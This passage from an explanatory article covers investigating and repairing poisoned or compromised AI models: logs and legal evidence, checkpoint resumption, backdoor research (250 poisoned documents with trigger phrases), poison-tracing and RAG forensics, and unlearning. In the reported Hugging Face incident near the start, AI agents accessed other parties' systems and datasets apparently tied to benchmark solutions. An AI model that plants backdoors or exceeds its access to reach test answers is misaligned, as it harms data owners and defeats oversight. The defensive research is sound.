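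Anyone who downloaded a model before 11 July can check whether the file has changed since then by comparing their copy's hash with the one the Hub lists for the current file. Thousands of people may have such a copy of a popular model, but if nobody downloaded a model, the owner's original may be the only independent copy to compare against.

Adrien Carreira, one of the second report's authors, told Fortune that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud provider was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. This is reassuring about the commands that staff recovered, but the company would need the provider's own complete log to establish the same about commands missing from the agents' logs.

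Hugging Face has since corrected the second report. In the earlier wording, which skybrian quotes, the agents had accessed benchmark solutions stored in five customer datasets. In the later wording, which Schneier quotes, the names and files of the five datasets suggest a connection to such solutions. The change is small but sensible, because an access log can show that somebody opened a dataset but not that it held the right answers, which requires comparing the contents.

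Dubach describes two more corrections. The company now distinguishes the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days the agents spent inside its systems. An investigator who searched only the shorter period would miss the preparations. On 30 July the company clarified that the benchmark's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test and that an unknown third party had set up the software on the outside machine. Dubach argues that dated corrections are a sign of honest reporting and that silently changing the claims would be the real failure.

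### Whether ordinary logs help when a model is compromised

*When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (Legal 500, 2026) is more pessimistic about ordinary records, arguing that the usual logs and file checks offer little help "when no reliable forensic records are generated". That argument depends mostly on the records being missing, and a lab can decide to create them.

One of the article's reasons is that poisoning may happen weeks or months before anybody notices odd behaviour. This is true of the altered shard, but it is a reason to keep logs longer. If the lab turned on data events and keeps the entries for a year, it can find the write from day 20 as easily on day 75 as on day 21.

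In a case like the example lab's, the records show the tampering as a single write, with a time, a key and before-and-after copies. If an intruder replaces the finished weights, their hash no longer matches the signed manifest. The article also says that evidence of a compromised model is probabilistic, because tampering shifts the model's outputs in subtle ways that look like normal drift. This applies to evidence from the outputs, not to the write record or the hash check.

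The Hugging Face investigation relied mostly on conventional evidence such as file hashes, commit histories and network logs. But the case doesn't settle the argument, because as far as anyone knows, the agents didn't alter a model.

The article is more convincing about attacks that involve no unusual access to the lab's storage. If somebody poisoned a web page before the lab collected it, the logs show a normal download and the hashes match. If somebody copies a model's behaviour by sending it many questions, the log contains every question, but each one looks like normal use of the service.

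Storage logs also can't show whom a poisoned model has harmed. To find the people affected, the lab would need records of requests and answers, and it would still have to show that the altered shard caused a particular bad answer. Tracing poisoned samples by their effect on the model may help establish that link. The need to establish it also supports the article's advice to include machine-learning specialists among the investigators.

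Its advice on contracts is the most useful part for companies that rent a model instead of training one, because the vendor then holds nearly all the relevant logs and the contract might not require it to share them. A customer should negotiate the right to see those logs, and a minimum retention period, before an incident.

### Using the records in court

Nelson and colleagues accept that organisations may not follow formal evidence procedures in every incident, since most malware cases never lead to a prosecution. But the example lab can't know on day 75 whether it will sue a contractor or help the police, and evidence handled carelessly at the start is hard to repair later.

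Rules for using records as evidence differ between countries. In US federal courts, whoever presents a record has to show that it is what they claim it is. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to do this with a written certificate instead of testifying, both for records that a reliable system generated and for copies of electronic files. The usual way to show that a copy is faithful is to check that its hash matches the original's.

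The lab also needs a chain of custody, which is a record of who collected each item, where and when they collected it, and who has held it since. For the altered shard, this would include the version ID, the SHA-256 hash and the name of the person who copied it. Logs from somebody else's machine need more explanation. If Hugging Face presented the agents' logs in court, it would have to explain how it retrieved them and why it believes they are complete enough to rely on.

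Routine records carry more weight than records made for an investigation. The US rule on business records covers those that an organisation made at the time of the events as a regular practice, unless something suggests they are untrustworthy. A log that had been running for months before day 20 fits this rule well, but a report that staff write two weeks after an incident does not. The lab should therefore expect to present the raw logs and have an expert explain the reconstruction. If an AI model decoded or sorted the entries, the expert would have to show that the method was reliable.

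The other side may argue that somebody altered the log or that the system was faulty. Hash chains and outside copies of the log's head help answer the first objection. British courts have faced both problems. Over some 15 years, they convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, largely on records from an accounting system called Horizon. In 2019 the High Court in London found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that the supplier's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the branch's knowledge. The example lab should be ready to say which of its administrators can change a log and how a change would be detected.

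Even a flawless log links an action only to a credential. To link the stolen key to a person, the lab would need other evidence, such as records from that person's devices or from the account that received the stolen data. Intent is harder still to prove. Schneier asks why the US authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Many offences under that law require that someone acted knowingly or intentionally. The 17,613 recovered actions show what the agents did, but evidence of what people at OpenAI intended or foresaw would have to come from other sources, such as the test plans and the discussions about which safeguards to turn off.

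## Choosing a clean version and rebuilding the model

The investigators have dated the bad write to day 20 and accepted v1, the version before it, as clean. The lab can restore the shard if it still has v1, but it must repair the finished model separately.

### Three ways to repair a model

Replacing a file is the easiest repair. If somebody altered the finished weights after day 61, the lab hashes a stored copy, checks the hash against the signed manifest and loads the copy onto its serving machines. The same repair works for a template or configuration file that somebody edited after training. However, if an intruder changed the weights between the end of training and the signing, the manifest would match the altered weights. The lab can rule this out by exporting the weights again from the run's last checkpoint and comparing the two files.

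In the example, swapping in another copy of the finished weights would not help, because every copy comes from a run that read the altered shard. But the lab may be able to resume from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the run made a single pass over the data and saved a checkpoint at the end of each of its 32 days. The record of the reading order shows that the run read the altered shard on day 46, so the checkpoint from the end of day 45 was saved before then. The lab restores v1, loads that checkpoint and repeats days 46 to 61, which takes 16 days instead of 32.

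Researchers already resume large runs this way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from the middle of its original run. They could because Pythia's developers had published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer state, which is the training software's running record of past updates.

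Retraining from scratch is necessary only when there is no clean point to resume from. This happens if the run shuffled individual documents across the whole dataset, if the altered shard was among the first it read, or if somebody changed the tokenizer before day 30.

| Repair | When it is enough | What the lab needs | Training repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the files | Somebody altered them after training | A verified copy | None |
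| Resume | The run read the bad data late, at a known point | A full checkpoint from before that point, and clean data | 16 of 32 days in the example |
| Retrain | No clean checkpoint exists | Clean data, code and settings | All 32 days |

Before resuming training, a lab should hash the checkpoint and compare the hash with the lineage record. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a poisoned checkpoint enters a training run and carries its fault into the resulting model. The intruder in the example held the training job's key, so he could have written to the checkpoints too.

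The lab should also delete any processed copies of the shard. Training jobs often read text that a script has already converted into numbers and stored on the cluster. If the script made that copy from v2, the resumed run will read the altered text again, even though the bucket now contains v1.

Before starting the 16-day repair, the lab can check that it has found the right shard. It runs day 46 twice from the same checkpoint, once with v1 of the shard and once with v2, and gives both models the prompts that revealed the fault. If only the v2 model misbehaves, the shard is very probably the cause. If both misbehave, something else is wrong as well. If neither does, the fault may need data from later in the run to appear, or the lab may have the wrong shard. The test takes only one extra day of computing, because the v1 run is also the first day of the repair.

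### What resumable checkpoints cost

A lab needs only the 140 GB of final weights to run the model, but to resume training properly it also needs the optimizer state. In a common arrangement, each parameter has a 2-byte working copy, a 4-byte precise copy and two 4-byte running averages. That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 GB per checkpoint and about 31 TB for all 32 checkpoints.

Storing the 31 TB costs about $630 a month at two cents per gigabyte per month. If the run uses 1,000 chips at an illustrative two dollars an hour each, every repeated day costs $48,000, so resuming from day 45 saves nearly $770,000. Keeping the checkpoints is well worth the money even if the chance of needing one is small, but they have to be kept long enough. By day 75 the checkpoint from day 45 is 30 days old, and a clean-up script that empties the run's folder once the final weights are out would have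 deleted it two weeks earlier.

A lab short of storage space can keep the weights for every day and the full state for every fourth day. This takes about 11 TB and adds at most three days to a repair.

### Searching for the last clean checkpoint

Without a record of the reading order, the lab can test the checkpoints themselves. It knows that the last one, from day 61, has the fault, so the first bad checkpoint is one of 32. A binary search halves the candidates with each test:

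1. The checkpoint from day 45 behaves normally, so the fault came later.
2. The one from day 53 misbehaves, so the fault came by then.
3. Day 49 misbehaves.
4. Day 47 misbehaves.
5. Day 46 misbehaves.

Five tests identify day 46 as the first bad checkpoint and day 45 as the one to resume from. The tests use only the weights, so the search works just as well with the cheaper storage plan.

The search works only if a test reveals the fault. It fails on a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because all 32 checkpoints pass, including the last. *ToxScreen* (2026), which tests methods for finding backdoors in a model without access to its training data, reports that poisoning barely changed scores on ordinary tasks. However, some of its poisoned models gave markedly different results on tests of truthfulness and were easier for users to talk out of their safety rules. A lab that doesn't know the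 trigger could plot both measures across its checkpoints and look for a jump, though a jump might have a harmless cause and a backdoor might not produce one.

The fault also has to persist once it appears. If it disappears and comes back, a single passing test can lead the search to the wrong half of the run.

### Data that was bad when the lab first stored it

All of this assumes a clean version exists. If someone poisoned web pages before the lab collected them, versioning only preserves the poisoned data, and the lab has no clean version to restore.

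It takes surprisingly few such pages. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest experiment on the question so far. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They repeated each setting three times and varied the amount of clean text in some, for a total of 72 models.

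Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random words or word fragments. A poisoned model should therefore write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text looks random, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

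The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were still enough, at only 0.00016% of its training data. If attackers needed a fixed percentage of the training data, as had been expected, large models would be much harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, and with one that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset to adapt a finished model. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

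In the example, 250 documents would be one in eight million of the whole dataset, or one in 800 of a single shard. But the example model is more than five times the size of the largest in the study, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier results on that as inconclusive.

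Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty is getting any text into a training set, and someone who controls one page can make it longer. That is reasonable for outsiders, but the intruder on day 20 already had access and could have poisoned all 200,000 documents in the shard.

The experiment also exposes a weakness in the checkpoint search. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, Anthropic's charts show no effect until somewhere between 45% and 75% of the way through training, by which time the models had read roughly 110 to 190 of those documents. A lab that resumed from the last checkpoint to pass its test would therefore start with a model that had already partly learned the poisoned behavior. If the remaining data still contained some poisoned documents, the new run might need fewer of them than usual to produce the full effect.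 It is safer to go back to a checkpoint from before the first poisoned document, if the lab can identify that document.

Continuing to train on clean text until the backdoor wears off doesn't look like a promising repair. Souly and colleagues tried this with the language switch for at least 1,700 further steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison, and they declined to generalize from three cases. In the example, the run completed 117,500 steps on other text after the altered shard, and the fault was still noticeable on day 75.

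### Tracing bad behaviour to the documents behind it

When storage records can't separate good data from bad, investigators can start from the model's behaviour and work backwards. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced the method for classifiers, models that sort inputs such as pictures into categories. The investigator needs the model, all of its training data and one input that the attacker used successfully. The procedure then removes innocent data until only the poison is left:

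1. For each training example, estimate how the model's weights would change if the model had never learned from it.
2. Use these estimates to divide the examples into two groups.
3. Make the model approximately forget one group, then give it the attacker's input again.
4. If the attack works as well as before, mark that group as innocent and set it aside.
5. Divide what remains, and stop when no further group can be cleared.

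The test in step 4 compares two losses:

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

Here x is the attacker's input and y is the wrong answer he wanted. F is the original model and F⁻ is the model after forgetting the group. A low loss means the model gives the wrong answer confidently. If the loss doesn't rise when the model forgets a group, the attack didn't depend on that group.

Shan and colleagues tested this on images and on malware detection, with up to 2.6 million training examples. Between 98.4% and 99.8% of the examples they flagged were poisoned, and they found 96.8% to 99.9% of all the poisoned examples. The slowest case took about three and a half hours. In one test, leaving the poisoned examples they had missed out of the training data lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, so those examples had hardly contributed to the attack.

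These figures are impressive, but they come from a much easier problem. In the tests on the three backdoor attacks, 10% of the training data was poisoned by default. In the example, 250 poisoned documents among two billion would be a share 800,000 times smaller. A method that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would give the lab two million false leads. The lab should therefore narrow the search first, using the version history or each document's source or collection date, and only then trace by effect.

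Tracing also needs an example of the attack. With a backdoor that nobody has triggered, there is no input to start from.

Work on language models has progressed since then, mostly on fine-tuning data, which is far smaller. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) follows gradients through a model's internal representations of text instead of through its weights. The method was tested on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5% (again 250) were poisoned. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, it picked out the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on weight gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

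*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) makes the ordinary gradient approach much faster. The method computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and compresses the result to 64 numbers per layer. Eight H100 chips can process 939,343 fine-tuning examples this way in about an hour. At that speed, the 200,000 documents in a suspect shard would take about 13 minutes, though a 70-billion-parameter model and longer documents would take more time.

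They tested accuracy on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples by how closely each one's gradient matched the gradients of the models' harmful answers. An insecure example outscored a secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% in a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance.

Even the better result wouldn't identify a culprit in the example. If 250 documents in the shard were poisoned and the method did as well there, an average poisoned document would still rank below some 27,000 clean ones. Reddy and colleagues instead use their scores as a filter. When they removed the worst-scoring 20% of a public fine-tuning set, an automated attack on the resulting models' safety rules succeeded up to 22% less often. Discarding a fifth of the data is acceptable when the aim is a safer model and the rest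 is plentiful, but being in that fifth is useless as evidence against whoever supplied the data. The experiment also didn't involve a deliberately planted backdoor, so it doesn't show how well the method would find one.

In federated learning, many organisations train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, so there is no common dataset to search. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to trace the fault to particular participants instead.

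Labs that receive regular deliveries from a supplier can also check later deliveries against early ones, if the early ones were clean. Esfandiari and colleagues developed a statistical test that compares a possibly poisoned dataset with a clean sample from the same source. They prove that the test does better than guessing against any effective attack, however much computing power the attacker has, provided the clean data meets certain conditions. That guarantee is weak, but in experiments on traffic signs and small photographs, the error rates were within about a percentage point of those of the best existing methods. The need for a clean sample is a good reason to keep an old delivery after training on it has stopped.

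### Poisoned retrieval databases

Many companies connect a language model to a database of documents, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, the system finds the most relevant texts and adds them to the prompt. An attacker who plants a false text in the database can change the answers without altering the model. To repair the system, the company only has to delete the text from the database and from the search index built on it.

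*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system for finding poisoned texts. When a user reports a wrong answer, the system retrieves the five texts most relevant to the question and asks a language model whether each one is designed to induce that answer. It sets aside the texts the model flags and retrieves replacements until it has five that are not flagged.

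The researchers tested RAGForensics against three kinds of attack on three collections of questions, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. A version of Shan and colleagues' method adapted for the same task missed up to 63% of the poisoned texts. RAGForensics' overall accuracy stayed above 97% even when attackers who knew how it worked added a sentence claiming that the text led to the correct answer.

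Zhang and colleagues assume that users report wrong answers and that the operator can read the whole database. Their method also works only when the attacker wants one particular answer, because random wrong answers give the judging model nothing to match against.

The judging model is instructed to assess only whether a text leads to the wrong answer, regardless of whether the text is true, so it can flag an outdated page or an honest mistake along with the poison. This hardly matters for the repair, since the operator wants to remove both. Before accusing anyone, the operator should check who added the text and when, which requires a version history and an audit log for the database.

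A reported answer may also be wrong because of the model itself. To check, the operator deletes the flagged texts and asks the question again. If the answer stays the same, then according to Zhang and colleagues, poisoned texts were not the cause.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, without repeating the training. For the example lab, it might replace 16 days of computing with a few hours.

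Machine unlearning isn't reliable enough yet. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, giving each method a complete list of the poisoned examples. The example lab could compile such a list by comparing v1 with v2. No method removed the effects of every type of poisoning, even with ample computing power, and a method that worked on one task could fail on another.

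One of the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues is useful because it doesn't rely on the model misbehaving. They added faint random noise to some training examples and recorded it. After unlearning, they checked whether the model's gradients still lined up with that noise more than with noise not used in training. If so, traces of the data remained. They conclude that the unlearning methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer little benefit over retraining.

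Rebuilding is harder when the lab has identified only some of the poisoned data, which is often the case. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, 2024) found that most methods fail unless the lab has identified most of the bad data. Even retraining from scratch without the flagged data fails, because the new model relearns the fault from whatever the lab missed. The 250-document result shows how high the identified share can need to be. If an attacker planted 2,000 documents and the lab found 80% of them, 400 would remain, well above the 250 that were enough in those experiments. To get down to 100, the lab would have to find 95%.

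Some unlearning methods are designed to work with only a partial list of the poisoned data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on an earlier such method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Such a method might one day do better than retraining when much of the poison is still unidentified. For now, a lab could use unlearning as a stopgap until the resumed run finishes, but it should restrict what the patched model is allowed to do.

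### Adapted versions and cached copies

The version that the lab adapted for a customer on day 70 started from the bad weights. The extra training may have weakened the fault, but Esfandiari and colleagues cite research in which further training did not remove the errors. The lab should treat every model derived from those weights as affected until it has evidence otherwise.

The lab can rebuild the model's adapted versions only after the resumed training run finishes. It then repeats each adaptation from the new weights, which is quick compared with the resumed run if the lab kept the customer's data and settings. Many adapted versions consist of an adapter, a small file of adjustments that the software adds to the parent model's weights. The lab should train a new adapter for the new parent. Reusing the old one would save time, but it was fitted to the old weights and may have built on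 their fault.

A fault can also pass between models that share no weights. Esfandiari and colleagues warn that if the lab used the bad model to write training text for a smaller one, the poisoning can spread through that text. The smaller model's lineage record has no parent entry, so the lab has to search the manifests for datasets the bad model produced.

Recalling the copies in use is mostly administrative work. On its own machines, the lab can set the deployment system to refuse any file whose hash is on a blocklist. The lab also has to restart the servers, because a running server keeps the weights in memory and will continue to use them after the file is deleted.

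Customers need the hashes of the bad files, since a name such as "version 2" may refer to different files in different places. The signature on the bad files still verifies, so a signature check alone won't warn them. Customers who pinned their systems to the bad version will keep loading it until the lab removes it from its registry. Their jobs will then fail, which is inconvenient but better than unknowingly running the bad version. The lab should keep one locked copy as evidence, stored where no system can deploy it.

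A hash search misses converted copies. People often compress a model to fit on a smaller machine by rounding its weights, and the compressed file has a different hash but probably the same fault. The recall notice should therefore ask customers to look for both the bad files and anything they made from them. If the lab also published the weights, it can withdraw them from the download site, but it cannot delete them from the computers of people who never read the notice.
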